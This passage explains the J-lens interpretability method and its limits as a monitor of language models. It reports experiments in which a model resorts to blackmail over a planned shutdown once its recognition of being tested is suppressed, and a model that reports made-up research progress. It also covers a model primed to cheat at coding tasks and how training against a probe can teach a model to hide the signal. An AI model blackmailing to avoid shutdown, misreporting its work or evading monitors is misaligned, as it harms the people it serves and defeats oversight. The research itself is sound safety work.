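Here W is the model's output layer, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before it. Replacing Jₗh with h would give the logit lens. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. If a small change raises the score of "fraud" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, the average effect is zero. If it raises the score by 3 in one and by 1 in the other, the average is 2, and the change counts toward "fraud" in every text.

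To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the hidden state alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So these models often use the unwritten step that the lens finds.

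In another experiment, the researchers built a probe direction by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied the same unwritten step, then subtracting the average over all steps. They split this direction into a part made of J-lens directions, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-lens part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping only the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when they held the J-lens part at its original values. A probe may therefore get most of its signal from a part of the hidden state that has little influence on this kind of reasoning.

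A word in the J-lens list may also have no effect on the current task. "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether Sonnet 4.5 was naming the language of a passage or continuing it. Swapping "Spanish" with "French" made the model name French as the language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An overseer who sees "blackmail" in the list would need an intervention to find out whether the word affects the model's next action.

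Gurnee and colleagues tried such an intervention in a staged test. Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments connected with tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test. The model's text was also informative in this case, since it wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of the unaltered runs and 3% of the runs with the directions removed.

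Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, questions this experiment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Removing the directions may change the model's behavior by stopping it from writing words such as "fake", since what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect. Removing the directions only while the model reads the emails would answer part of the objection.

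The J-lens seems most useful when a model does something puzzling. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress instead. The J-lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at a position inside the results. This suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. An auditor could test the explanation by giving the model more believable results.

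The same readings would be harder to use as automatic alarms. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had trained on documents about cheating at programming tasks. At the start of the model's responses to ordinary coding requests, the J-lens gave words such as "fake" and "secretly", even before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. This is useful evidence that something is wrong with the model, but an alarm about a particular response could still be false. Nanda, who replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

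Monitoring J-lens directions will also miss some things, because the lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. A model may also carry out well-practised behaviour without using these directions, as it did when it continued the Spanish passage. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that such monitoring is sufficient.

Their results also support the view that written steps can help a model reach its answer. They removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Performance on grade-school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in its hidden states.

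### Access, labels and transfer

A business that uses a model through a developer's online service usually receives text but no hidden states, so it has to rely on the developer's probe readings or run an open-weight model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announces open-source code for the J-lens and a demonstration on open-weight models. The method needs only modest computing power, since Nanda's replication used just 25 texts of 128 tokens each.

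Labels are a harder problem, because probes for genuine reasoning have to learn from stand-ins such as the model's final answer. Labels based on interventions, such as whether altering a step changes the answer, are closer to measuring genuine reasoning but require many extra runs. For rare misbehaviour, developers can train a model to misbehave and use its hidden states as examples. But Nanda warns that such training tends to disturb a model's internals, for instance by keeping the training topic active all the time. A probe could learn to detect that disturbance, which might be absent in a model that misbehaves for other reasons.

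A probe can also lose accuracy on new tasks, as Boppana and colleagues' probes did when moved from general exam questions to harder science questions. Nabi found that further training can rotate the direction a probe depends on. Even a moderate loss of accuracy matters when true cases are rare. If the false-alarm rate in the base-rate example rose from 5% to 10%, there would be 990 false alarms, and only 8% of all alarms would be right. Developers would therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations, and again after each model update. Training a model against a probe can make the probe's readings weaker evidence, because the model may learn to stop producing the signal the probe detects without giving up the behaviour.
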